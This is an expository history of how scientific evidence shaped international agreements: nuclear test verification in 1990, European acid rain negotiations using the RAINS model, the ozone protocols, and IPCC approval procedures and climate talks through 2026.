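On 1 June 1990, the governments signed new protocols to the 1974 treaty and its companion treaty on peaceful explosions. According to Timerbaev, the protocols allowed inspectors to visit the other country's site during preparations, take rock samples, examine the canister and measure the shock wave. These measurements would help to calibrate the seismic ones. The two sides would also exchange information about their test sites and testing programmes. The Soviet Union was accepting far more intrusion than the 1974 treaty had required.

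On 25 September the Senate approved both treaties unanimously. Its resolution supported continued weapons testing and called for negotiations towards a complete test ban.

Moscow did not get the further limits it wanted. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* (March 1988) reported that the Reagan administration had promised that talks on capping the number of tests and lowering the 150-kiloton limit could begin once the treaties were ratified. When the Bush administration sent the treaties to the Senate, it said they would have to operate for an unspecified period before such talks could begin.

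The treaties came into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had held its last nuclear test on 24 October, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the new rules. Public protest had more to do with the end of testing in Kazakhstan than the treaties did. In February 1989 two underground tests there released radioactive material into the air, and a popular movement formed to demand that the site close. The last test at the site was in October 1989.

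### Changed beliefs or political cover

Van der Vink and Paine call the argument over verifying the 150-kiloton limit "largely spurious". They accuse officials of using it to delay a complete test ban. They also think the agencies judging whether Washington could verify a treaty had a conflict of interest, because those agencies wanted to keep testing. CORRTEX could not verify compliance with a complete ban, since it works only if the testing country announces the explosion and gives inspectors weeks to prepare.

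The administration's behaviour supports part of this account. In June 1988 it told Congress that comparing CORRTEX with seismic stations on Soviet territory would serve "no practical purpose", while complaining that seismologists lacked data. Lamb found no explanation of why the United States needed an accuracy of a factor of 1.3. With that accuracy, a test of 164 kilotons would still have one chance in four of appearing legal. But it is hard to see what military advantage the extra 14 kilotons would bring.

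It is less certain that the dispute delayed a complete ban. On the day of Kearsarge, the White House repeated that American testing had to continue (Reagan Library, 1988). The administration would probably have rejected a complete ban even if everyone had trusted seismology. The technical argument still helped the administration, because concerns about Soviet cheating were easier to defend in public than a wish to develop new warheads.

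The experiment seems to have had little effect on what Washington thought of CORRTEX. Before Kearsarge, the White House hoped the experiment would give Moscow the information it needed to accept the method. On the day of the Shagan explosion, the White House declared in another statement, held at the Reagan Library, that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective, although Palenykh did not expect detailed discussion of the data to begin for another month. The high readings at Kearsarge had not changed the American position.

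In June 1988 the director of the US arms control agency, William Burns, told Congress that the evidence as a whole strengthened earlier findings of a "likely" Soviet violation. By February 1990 the government had stopped saying "likely". Hafemeister attributed this change to the on-site measurements, but a new president had also taken office in between, and relations with Moscow had improved. Burns had also said that the United States called violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. If uncertainty was enough to justify the accusation, an agreed way of measuring tests could help to end it almost regardless of the results.

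The Soviet government had been moving towards on-site measurement before either explosion. It had suggested experiments at both test sites in April 1987, and by March 1988 the two governments seemed close to agreement on verification. A Soviet foreign ministry official later told Paine that Moscow had wanted "not to offend" the Reagan and Bush administrations because it hoped for agreements on strategic missiles and conventional forces. Van der Vink and Paine also speculate that Soviet weapons scientists saw CORRTEX as a way to relieve pressure for a complete test ban. The Soviet government may therefore have accepted CORRTEX mainly as a political concession, which the experiment allowed it to justify on technical grounds.

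The experiment probably changed what both sides thought was practical, and the available evidence suggests that this experience mattered more to the 1990 agreement than any of the yield figures. Forty-six American experts took part at Semipalatinsk, one of the most closely guarded places in the Soviet Union, and the test still went ahead on schedule. Robinson doubted that anyone in the programme could have imagined this a year earlier, and Palenykh said much the same. Planning had already persuaded American officials that they could receive Soviet visitors without giving away weapon secrets. Carrying out the experiment gave both governments better grounds to expect that inspections would work and that a large violation would be hard to hide.

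### From test measurements to securing nuclear material

Mikhailov said the main result of the experiment was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, rather than the verification procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of a Soviet weapons laboratory, thought the most important result was trust. He remembered an American at Semipalatinsk saying that after meeting Soviet people, he couldn't imagine the two countries starting a war. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory at the time, also pointed to trust and friendship in *Side-by-Side as Equals* (Los Alamos Science, 1996), and named the experiment as one of two origins of the laboratories' later cooperation.

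The contacts eventually led American and Russian laboratories to cooperate on sensitive problems, including the control of nuclear materials. In 1990 Mikhailov invited American weapons scientists to visit the Soviet Union's secret nuclear cities, according to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he became Russia's first minister of atomic energy and used his position to protect the scientists' joint work. Hecker visited the closed city of Sarov in February 1992.

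In *Epilogue*, Hecker (2023) credits this cooperation with playing a critical part in reducing the dangers that followed the Soviet collapse. Looking back after nearly 25 years, he wrote that nobody had stolen, sold or diverted a Russian nuclear weapon and that only a minimal amount of nuclear material had gone missing. Hecker had helped to lead the programme he was judging, and Russian guards and officials had their own reasons to prevent theft. Still, the 1990 invitation is good evidence that the experiment had lasting effects, because Mikhailov gave Americans access to places the test ban treaty did not require him to open.

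## Acid rain and the ozone layer, 1979 to 1994

While Washington and Moscow argued about seismic waves, their blocs also negotiated over sulphur dioxide. Burning coal and oil releases this gas, which turns to acid in the air and can fall as rain in another country. East and West signed a convention on air pollution in 1979, and in 1994 European negotiators used a computer model to help decide how much each country should cut its sulphur emissions. Between those dates, governments also agreed to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Scientific assessments informed these agreements far more directly than nuclear winter research informed arms control.

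### A convention both blocs could sign

In 1976 the Soviet government proposed a European conference on the environment, which several Western governments dismissed as propaganda. In *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a history written by participants in the negotiations, the Soviet official Valentin Sokolovsky recalls that Soviet experts chose acid rain as a subject partly because the Nordic countries already wanted action on it. A Soviet study had also found that far more acid rain blew into the European part of the Soviet Union than blew out to the west, and estimated the damage to farming at more than $150 million a year.

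Norway and the Soviet Union agreed in 1978 to press together for a convention. Britain doubted that acid rain crossed borders at all. But EMEP, a shared monitoring programme, had begun collecting data in 1977, and by the end of 1978 its first results had confirmed the Nordic countries' claims. Sokolovsky says this put the British delegation "in a corner".

Lars Björkbom, who later chaired the convention's strategy group, gives a more political explanation in the same book. He says détente was failing, and both blocs wanted a safe subject to keep talking about and had no better one. The text they signed in November 1979 fits his account, because the parties promised only that they "shall endeavour to limit" pollution (UNECE, *Updated Handbook for the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*, 2015). UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, had members from both blocs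 and hosted the talks. Most Western governments opposed specific cuts because they did not believe the East would carry them out. EMEP's data had shown that the pollution crossed borders, but could not remove this distrust.

### Measuring sulphur without mapping Soviet industry

EMEP had modelling centres in Oslo and Moscow. To work out where sulphur came down, the modellers needed to know how much each square of a grid across Europe emitted. The Soviet Union refused to supply these figures because they would have revealed where its industry was.

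Soviet specialists offered to do the calculation for their own territory and report only how much sulphur crossed the western border, for each 150-kilometre stretch and at least every six hours. Their model had already tracked fallout from nuclear tests. Western experts accepted the arrangement, and until 1991 the Moscow centre did the same for Soviet allies. Other countries got figures for the sulphur that affected them but could not check the emissions behind those figures.

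EMEP's main product was a table, which modellers called the "blame matrix", of how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country. In the table for 2000, British sources deposited about 13,300 tonnes of sulphur on Norway, more than three times as much as Norway's own sources did.

The first binding cuts owed little to such calculations. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol in Helsinki to reduce their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 percent between 1980 and 1993. Dieter Jost, a West German negotiator, remembers that a "very simple calculation" about filters on power stations persuaded officials in one afternoon and evening in Munich. West Germany had dropped its opposition in 1982, after news magazines publicised its dying forests. The Soviet Union was already converting power stations to gas and planned to cut emissions by 43 percent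 anyway. Björkbom suspects that the Soviet government also hoped to divide NATO, whose members were then quarrelling over new American missiles in West Germany.

Every party met the target, and together they cut their emissions by more than half. But some countries that had refused to sign made similar cuts, so the protocol may have had little effect.

### How RAINS worked

Britain and the United States had objected in 1983 that the 30 percent figure had no scientific basis, and Björkbom concedes that they were right. Equal percentage cuts also did not reflect that a tonne of sulphur does far more damage in some places than in others.

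The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began building a model called RAINS in 1983 to deal with this. Scientific organisations from both blocs had founded the institute in 1972 and funded its work. Hordijk and Amann (2007), in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems*, say this joint backing spared the model the suspicion that a purely Russian or Swedish one would have met. They had both led work on RAINS, so their view is not independent, but there is other evidence that the model was acceptable in both East and West. In July 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, the Dutch and Polish environment ministers both signed a foreword to a summary of the model, *The RAINS Model of Acidification*.

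The calculation had five steps:

1. **Emissions.** The modellers estimated each country's sulphur emissions from its fuel use and pollution controls. They also ranked the further cuts it could make from cheapest to most expensive.
2. **Transport.** EMEP's matrix gave the fraction of each country's sulphur that landed in each grid square.
3. **Deposition.** Adding up the contributions from all countries gave the total falling on a square.
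4. **Critical loads.** The modellers compared this total with the critical load, the most sulphur an ecosystem can receive each year without long-term harm. Soils formed from limestone neutralise acid and have high critical loads, while those on granite have low ones. A Dutch centre compiled the map from figures that governments supplied.
5. **Least-cost cuts.** The computer searched for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would bring every square down to a chosen target.

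In symbols, if E_i is the emissions of country i, C_i its cost of getting down to that level, t_ij the amount that each unit of its emissions adds to square j, and T_j the target there, the computer minimised

C_1(E_1) + C_2(E_2) + …

while keeping t_1j E_1 + t_2j E_2 + … no higher than T_j in every square.

Suppose that countries A and B each emit 1,000 kilotonnes of sulphur a year, some of which falls on a lake district with a critical load of 0.5 grams per square metre. A lies upwind, so each 100 kilotonnes it emits adds 0.12 grams per square metre. Most of B's sulphur falls in the sea, so each 100 kilotonnes adds only 0.03 grams. The lakes therefore receive 1.5 grams, which is 1 gram above the critical load. The governments agree to remove 60 percent of this excess, which would reduce the total to 0.9 grams. Cuts cost €1,000 a tonne in A and €500 a tonne in B.

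| Option | A cuts (kilotonnes) | B cuts (kilotonnes) | Cost to A (€ million) | Cost to B (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal percentages | 400 | 400 | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Compromise | 450 | 200 | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Least cost | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

All three options protect the lakes equally well. B's cuts cost half as much per tonne as A's but twice as much per gram of pollution kept out of the lakes, so the cheapest plan requires no cuts from B. A would prefer equal percentage cuts. If B paid A €150 million to accept the cheapest plan, A would pay €350 million in total and B €150 million, and both would be better off than with equal percentage cuts.

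With such figures, A and B could argue about which row to choose instead of arguing indefinitely about who was to blame for the dead fish. In the bargaining model's terms, RAINS helped governments find deals within the range they would all accept, but it could not settle how to share the gains.

### From the model to the 1994 protocol

From 1989, negotiators asked the modellers for scenarios, discussed the results at their next meeting and sent back revised requests. They soon learned that no feasible cuts would bring sulphur below the critical load everywhere in Europe. They then invited each government to set a target for its own territory. However, an ambitious target in one country could impose large costs on its neighbours, and some governments never submitted one. The negotiators abandoned this approach in 1992.

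Norway suggested cutting the excess of sulphur deposition over critical loads by the same percentage everywhere. The final scenario, which became the basis of the agreement, cut it by 60 percent in each grid square. The benefits looked evenly shared, although the costs were not. The RAINS model predicted that under this scenario only 7 percent of ecosystems would still receive too much sulphur, compared with 30 percent in 1990.

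The resulting treaty, signed in Oslo in June 1994, set very different cuts for different countries. By 2000, Germany had to cut emissions by 83 percent from 1980 levels, Britain by 50 percent and Poland by 37 percent, while Greece and Portugal did not have to cut at all.

Hordijk and Amann write that governments adopted the scenario "with minor alterations". The United Nations' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution* (1994) suggests that some of the changes were more than minor. Under one clause, countries whose promised cuts did not match the model's allocation were to "make every effort to undertake revised obligations". Some governments also got more time; Britain, for example, had until 2010 to cut emissions by 80 percent. Outside North America, the treaty set emission limits for large new plants regardless of where their sulphur fell, which a pure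 least-cost plan would not do, and the map of critical loads was only a recommendation.

RAINS also depended on governments to report their own figures honestly. A country that wanted to do less could exaggerate its costs or claim that its soils were more resistant to acid than they were. Negotiators had some protection because two British-based models ran alongside RAINS until 1994. In a list reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, the researcher Willemijn Tuinstra includes both the comparison of the three models and the use of national data as reasons people trusted RAINS. National data made the results harder for a government to reject, even if they were not always the most accurate available.

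It is harder to tell how much sulphur the protocol kept out of the air. Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, estimated what each country would have done purely in its own interest and concluded that the treaty did not go far beyond that. Britain's change of position also had domestic causes. Björkbom says its resistance to sulphur cuts disappeared after the government defeated the coal miners' union and could deregulate the energy industry. The best-supported claim for RAINS is that it changed how governments divided up the cuts. Hordijk and Amann estimate the saving, compared with equal percentage cuts, at several billion euros a year.

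### Chlorine and the ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could destroy it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they survive long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine:

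Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can go on to destroy thousands more ozone molecules.

For a decade, predictions of ozone loss kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated the eventual loss at over 16 percent in 1979 and at 2 to 4 percent in 1984, so governments could choose the figure that suited them. About 150 scientists from 11 countries worked on the assessment *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, which NASA coordinated with UN and European sponsors. It estimated that the world would lose about 9 percent of its ozone by the second half of the 21st century if CFC emissions continued at the 1980 rate.

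Governments signed a general convention on ozone in Vienna in March 1985, before the assessment was published. British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that May, but nobody yet knew the cause. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates negotiating the Montreal Protocol therefore left the Antarctic hole out of their discussions. The protocol, signed in September 1987, was based on a forecast of ozone loss. It required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years. The Soviet Union signed after winning permission to finish factories already under construction.

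The US Senate approved the protocol unanimously on 14 March 1988 (Reagan, quoted in Sunstein 2007, *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). The next day the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, reported that ozone had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent over a broad band of the northern hemisphere since 1969. It also concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole.

The panel could not have influenced the Senate vote, but it probably changed the position of DuPont, the largest CFC producer. On 4 March the company's chairman had told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The price of substitutes had hardly changed in those 20 days, so the reversal is unusually good evidence that a finding changed a decision. In 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to phase out CFCs completely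 by 2000.

### Science or favourable costs

Benedick thought science had been indispensable to the agreement. In his 1992 study of the ozone talks, Haas credited an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials with much of the result, especially in Washington.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and the legal scholar Sunstein put more weight on costs. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. A government with those estimates has little need for a treaty to make it act. Sunstein later argued that Reagan saw a payoff in avoided cancers alone, according to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit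 thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012). Grundmann challenged this account in *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012).

British officials could read the same assessment as the Americans, yet Sunstein notes that Britain was much more reluctant to accept limits. So the science alone did not decide a government's position. Some Europeans also suspected that American companies already had substitutes ready to sell. DuPont had said in 1986 that it could develop them in about five years if regulation created a market.

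But the two explanations overlap, because the benefits in the American estimate were calculated from the scientists' predictions of ozone loss. Without those predictions, the estimate would have included only costs. The assessments therefore gave governments a reason to act, and because the costs were low, the predictions did not have to be very precise. If the benefits had been 90 percent lower, they would still have been about 17 times the cost.

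Other parts of the agreement explain why so many countries joined. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside the protocol, so staying out became expensive once the largest markets had joined. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that some rich countries had begun their own phase-outs before Montreal, and that the treaty was needed mainly to stop poorer countries near the equator from taking over the business. Neither the science nor the American estimate would have given China or India much reason to pay for the change themselves, but in London governments created a fund to help developing countries pay for it. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

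### Conditions the two cases share

In both cases, the countries causing much of the damage also suffered from it and had affordable ways to stop. Power stations could fit filters or switch to gas, and chemical companies could sell other products. Magraw (2008) stressed that CFCs came from far fewer activities than greenhouse gases do.

No government had to accept its rival's scientific claims on trust. Countries supplied their own data for the sulphur model, and the ozone assessments drew on scientists and sponsors from many countries. The agreements began with modest or crude commitments and provided for regular reviews, so governments could take new findings into account. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that governments reached both the 1985 sulphur agreement and the Vienna ozone convention without a model like RAINS. They began using the more demanding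 science after they had committed to talks.

The stakes also differed from those in arms control. The hardest ozone bargaining was between the United States and the European Community, which were commercial competitors but military allies. Cutting sulphur did not weaken either Cold War bloc against the other. Military secrecy did get in the way over the locations of Soviet factories, but the negotiators found a measurement that did not require Moscow to reveal them.

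## How governments and scientists agree on climate findings, from 1988 to the present

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has completed six assessments of climate science since it was founded in 1988. Scientists write the reports, but government delegates have to agree to every sentence of the summaries, a procedure called line-by-line approval. Governments therefore share more responsibility for the text than they ever did for the ozone assessments.

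### Why governments wanted a part in the science

At a 1985 workshop in Villach, Austria, scientists from several countries agreed that they expected a larger rise in global temperature in the first half of the twenty-first century than any in human history. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, had just secured the Vienna ozone convention and wanted a climate treaty next. In *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, Agrawala (1997) thinks the climate science was probably at least as strong as the ozone science had been. But a serious response to climate change might mean rebuilding the energy supply of whole economies, and no group of influential governments was pushing for a treaty. The Villach scientists had also spoken as individuals rather than on behalf of their governments.

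Three international bodies appointed a six-member advisory group in 1986. It had no budget and no duty to report to governments, and one observer compared its members to private consultants.

American agencies disagreed about what to do. The Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". The White House considered the evidence inconclusive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department liked the idea of a treaty but wanted governments to help settle the scientific arguments first. They compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science, which gave opponents of action more time and made an eventual treaty more feasible.

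Skodvin adds in *Origin and Design* that the United States probably wanted more control over the discussion of policy. Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the panel's first chair, had another reason for involving governments. He said many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had not taken part.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change first met in November 1988, two months after American scientists measured a Soviet nuclear test at Semipalatinsk. Britain chaired the working group on climate science, the Soviet Union chaired the one on impacts, and the United States chaired the one on possible responses. Governments had negotiated this division beforehand, and it gave both superpowers a stake in the result.

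Hughes reports that Haas, whose work on epistemic communities helped to explain the ozone agreement, suggests that the panel's intergovernmental nature stifles such a community. But Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, told Agrawala that the panel had educated many officials about climate change and made them more willing to negotiate.

### How a report is made

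The IPCC does no research of its own. Its authors, who are unpaid volunteers, assess studies that other scientists have published. The 2021 report on the physical science of climate change went through five stages:

1. **Scoping.** Experts drafted an outline, and governments approved it in 2017.
2. **Author selection.** Governments and observer organisations nominated scientists, and the working group's elected leaders chose 234 authors from 66 countries. Skodvin points out that when states make nominations, scientific merit is not necessarily the main criterion.
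3. **Review.** Experts commented on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments again on the final draft of the summary. The authors had to answer more than 78,000 comments.
4. **Approval.** Over two weeks in 2021, delegates and authors went through the summary sentence by sentence. Any delegation could object to a sentence, and the authors could refuse wording that the chapters did not support.
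5. **Acceptance.** Governments accepted the full chapters as a balanced account of the science, without debating each line. Authors then corrected any passages that did not match the approved summary.

Each full assessment contains a report from each of the three working groups and a final report that combines them. Governments also approve the summary of the final report. The last full assessment was completed in 2023.

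### What "very likely" means

IPCC authors use two scales for uncertainty. The confidence scale has five levels, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far the experts agree. Authors use the likelihood scale when they can put a probability on a result. "Likely" now means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "extremely likely" at least 95 percent.

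The conclusion on human causation became much firmer between 1990 and 2021:

| Report | Finding | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection of the effect "not likely for a decade or more" | None |
| 1995 | "A discernible human influence" on climate | None |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | 66–90% |
| 2007 | Greenhouse gases "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-20th century | Over 90% |
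| 2013 | Humans "extremely likely" the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century | 95–100% |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | None (stated as fact) |

The claim changed along with the probability. The 1995 report addressed whether any human influence was detectable, while the reports from 2001 to 2013 addressed whether it explained most of the recent warming. The 2021 report returned to whether there was an influence. It also estimated that humans had caused about 1.07 °C of warming since the late 19th century (likely range 0.8 to 1.3 °C), almost exactly as much as scientists had observed.

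The IPCC's numerical definitions of terms such as "likely" limit how far two governments can disagree while accepting the same sentence. In 2001, one government could have put the chance that greenhouse gases had caused most of the warming at 66 percent and another at 90 percent, and both could have accepted "likely". Two governments that accepted "extremely likely" in 2013 could differ by no more than 5 percentage points. The definitions limit disagreement only if officials use them, and experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of IPCC sentences often take "very likely" to mean well under 90 percent.

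### The 1995 sentence on human influence

Delegates met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve the summary of the second science report. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, both large oil exporters, opposed the statement that humans were already affecting the climate. The draft called the influence "appreciable". After delegates had tried many other adjectives, Bolin suggested "discernible", and every delegation accepted it.

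The chapter supporting the sentence then caused a second dispute. Its lead author, the American climate scientist Benjamin Santer, revised it after the meeting and removed several passages that stressed how uncertain attribution was. In the *Wall Street Journal* in June 1996, Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. Santer and his colleagues replied that they had made the changes in response to comments from reviewers and governments, as the panel's procedures required, and that the chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length.

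Seitz had a point about appearances, because readers could not easily tell whether the science had been changed to fit the summary. But he did not show that Santer's conclusion was wrong, and the next three science reports strengthened it. The IPCC has responded to accusations of political influence with increasingly detailed rules, which, according to Skodvin, have also made its assessments slower and more complicated.

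### The emissions figures removed in 2014

The dispute in Berlin in April 2014 was about how to group countries. The draft summary of the mitigation report, which covered ways to limit climate change, had figures that sorted countries by income and showed emissions growing fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that included China. The 1992 climate convention grouped countries differently and put most of the obligations on those already industrialised at the time. Several developing countries feared that the new groups would be used against them in the talks on what became the Paris Agreement. The authors and delegates could not agree, so the figures were removed from the summary.

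The deleted figures stayed in the full report and its technical summary, where anyone could read them. The deletion hid no data, but it prevented negotiators from citing the figures as approved by all governments.

People who worked on the report disagreed about how much this mattered. David Victor, an American political scientist who had co-led the opening chapter, thought governments had stripped out useful information. Navroz Dubash, an Indian policy researcher, and two colleagues argued that any way of grouping countries has political implications, which authors should have considered earlier. Dubash's point seems right for these figures, since grouping countries by their historical or per-person emissions would have made the same data look quite different.

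De Pryck draws a related distinction in *Governmental Approval*, based on observing the panel's sessions from 2014 to 2022. Some arguments during approval are about how to interpret the science or what is relevant to policy. But once a statement becomes tied to relations between states and the treaty talks, the session turns into diplomacy.

### What approval takes out and what it adds

The economist Robert Stavins, who co-led the 2014 chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject, including nearly all the explanations and examples. The general statements that remained were hard to object to but gave readers little information.

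His experience was not typical of whole summaries. Katharine Mach and colleagues compared drafts with approved texts and reported in 2016 that summaries usually grew during government review and approval, by 17 to 53 percent. Many of the changes clarified a statement or added context. A word count can miss the loss of one important figure, but the study suggests that approval involves more than deletion. The comparison also can't show what authors leave out of their drafts because they expect a government to object.

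Defenders of approval reply that a government can hardly disown a sentence its own delegates accepted. De Pryck writes that governments' ownership of a report builds throughout the process, starting when they decide whether to produce it.

The record since 2018 suggests that governments feel less ownership of the findings they approve than defenders of the process hope. In October 2018 governments, including the United States, approved a special report on 1.5 °C of warming, but the American delegation declared that acceptance by the panel "does not imply endorsement" of the findings. Two months later the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait stopped a climate conference from formally welcoming the report, without having to show that the science was wrong. Approval probably makes it harder to claim that a finding came from a foreign government or a handful of activists, but it does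 not commit anyone to praise the finding or act on it.

### Scientists, governments and leaders

Line-by-line approval directly shows only what governments formally accept. The best evidence of agreement among scientists comes from their research. In 2013 John Cook and colleagues published a study of 11,944 abstracts of climate papers. About a third took a position on the cause of recent warming, and 97 percent of those attributed it to humans. Critics objected that the 97 percent figure leaves out the other two thirds, although researchers writing specialised papers seldom restate what their field takes for granted.

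Leaders' sincere beliefs are much harder to establish. Eight days after American delegates helped approve the 1.5 °C report, President Donald Trump told CBS that he did not know whether climate change was man-made. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, praised the panel's first science report in 1990, but in a book published in 2002 she attacked what she saw as climate alarmism. She may have changed her mind, or she may always have had doubts. Her speeches can't show which, for the same reason that Gorbachev's later interviews can't show how much nuclear winter influenced him.

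Ripert's remark about officials is some evidence that taking part changed beliefs below the level of leaders. But he was recalling negotiations he had chaired, and officials can become more willing to talk because their instructions have changed.

### The American withdrawal

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered US agencies to withdraw from 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC. His memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), lists the panel among non-UN organisations, although two UN agencies founded it.

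The IPCC has no formal exit procedure. A country leaves by ceasing to attend, nominate authors and pay. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the American decision reports that the United States had already stopped doing all three in 2025. That March, it missed the session in Hangzhou, China, its first absence since the panel began. NASA also ended its contract to support the working group on mitigation. The United States had provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, roughly $67 million.

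American scientists are still taking part, nominated by universities and other groups, and 55 authors from American institutions are working on the seventh assessment's three main reports. Unless the US government returns, it will have approved none of the summaries of reports that Americans helped write. The panel's findings would then lose whatever influence government approval gives them with American officials, even if their scientific quality does not suffer.

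### The missing timetable

The other members have been unable to agree on when the seventh assessment should appear. Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three working group reports by 2028, in time for the second "global stocktake", a review of progress under the Paris Agreement. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya have resisted. Their reasons include scientific rigour, wider participation and the burden of reviewing drafts (Basu 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*).

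A session in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable. It did narrow the choice to four options, which Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets out:

| Option | Climate science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
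| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Governments nearly agree on the date of the science report, but they disagree over a delay of up to ten months in the reports on damage and on cutting emissions, which bear more directly on what countries should do. Under every option, those two reports would come too late for the stocktake's technical phase, which ends in June 2028, and could inform only the political phase, which concludes late that year.

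The worry about participation is real. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* reported that the Hangzhou session ran more than 30 hours over time and that many small delegations had to leave before the final decisions. But small island states and the least developed countries, which have the most trouble staffing such meetings, are among those asking for the faster schedule, so participation seems less convincing as the whole explanation for the delay.

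The Addis Ababa session also failed to agree a budget, which threatened to halt work at the end of the year. Members met again online in December and agreed the 2027 budget early on the 4th, but put off talks on the timetable until a March 2027 meeting in Singapore, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the science working group, called the panel's announcement "optimistic" and even "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

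Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had warned that the reports could be ready for the stocktake only if governments chose a timetable before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. The panel decides by consensus and that deadline is about to pass, so if he was right, the countries that wanted a later date have largely got it without having to persuade the others.

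## Why agreement on climate science did not bring agreement on climate policy

By 2007 governments had formally accepted that greenhouse gases were "very likely" causing most of the recent warming. In November 2026 their negotiators still could not agree whether a conference text should mention fossil fuels. Many countries adopted climate policies in between, and some cut their emissions a lot, but the cuts governments have pledged fall far short of what their own temperature goals require.

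### From Rio to Antalya

Four agreements mark the main stages of the bargaining.

| Agreement | Shared goal | Limits on emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Climate convention, 1992 | Prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate | Industrial countries aim, without obligation, to return to 1990 levels by 2000 |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | No new goal | Industrial countries must cut by about 5% on average from 1990 levels by 2008–2012 |
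| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Keep warming below 2 °C | Countries choose their own pledges |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Keep warming well below 2 °C and try for 1.5 °C | Every country must submit a pledge but chooses its size |

The goals became more precise and more countries took part, but the obligations became weaker. The Kyoto Protocol exempted developing countries, including China and India. Five months before governments adopted it, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that gave developing countries such an exemption or would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution did not dispute the science, and it called the exemption "environmentally flawed" because emissions from developing countries were rising fast. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

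China's position changed the most. It refused any limit at Kyoto, and at Copenhagen it offered only to emit less carbon dioxide per unit of economic output. In a joint announcement with the United States in 2014, it said its emissions would peak around 2030. In 2020 it promised carbon neutrality before 2060, and in 2025 it promised to cut emissions by 7 to 10 percent from their peak by 2035. Over the same period, the United States joined the Paris Agreement, left, rejoined and left again. Its second exit took effect on 27 January 2026, and it is due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

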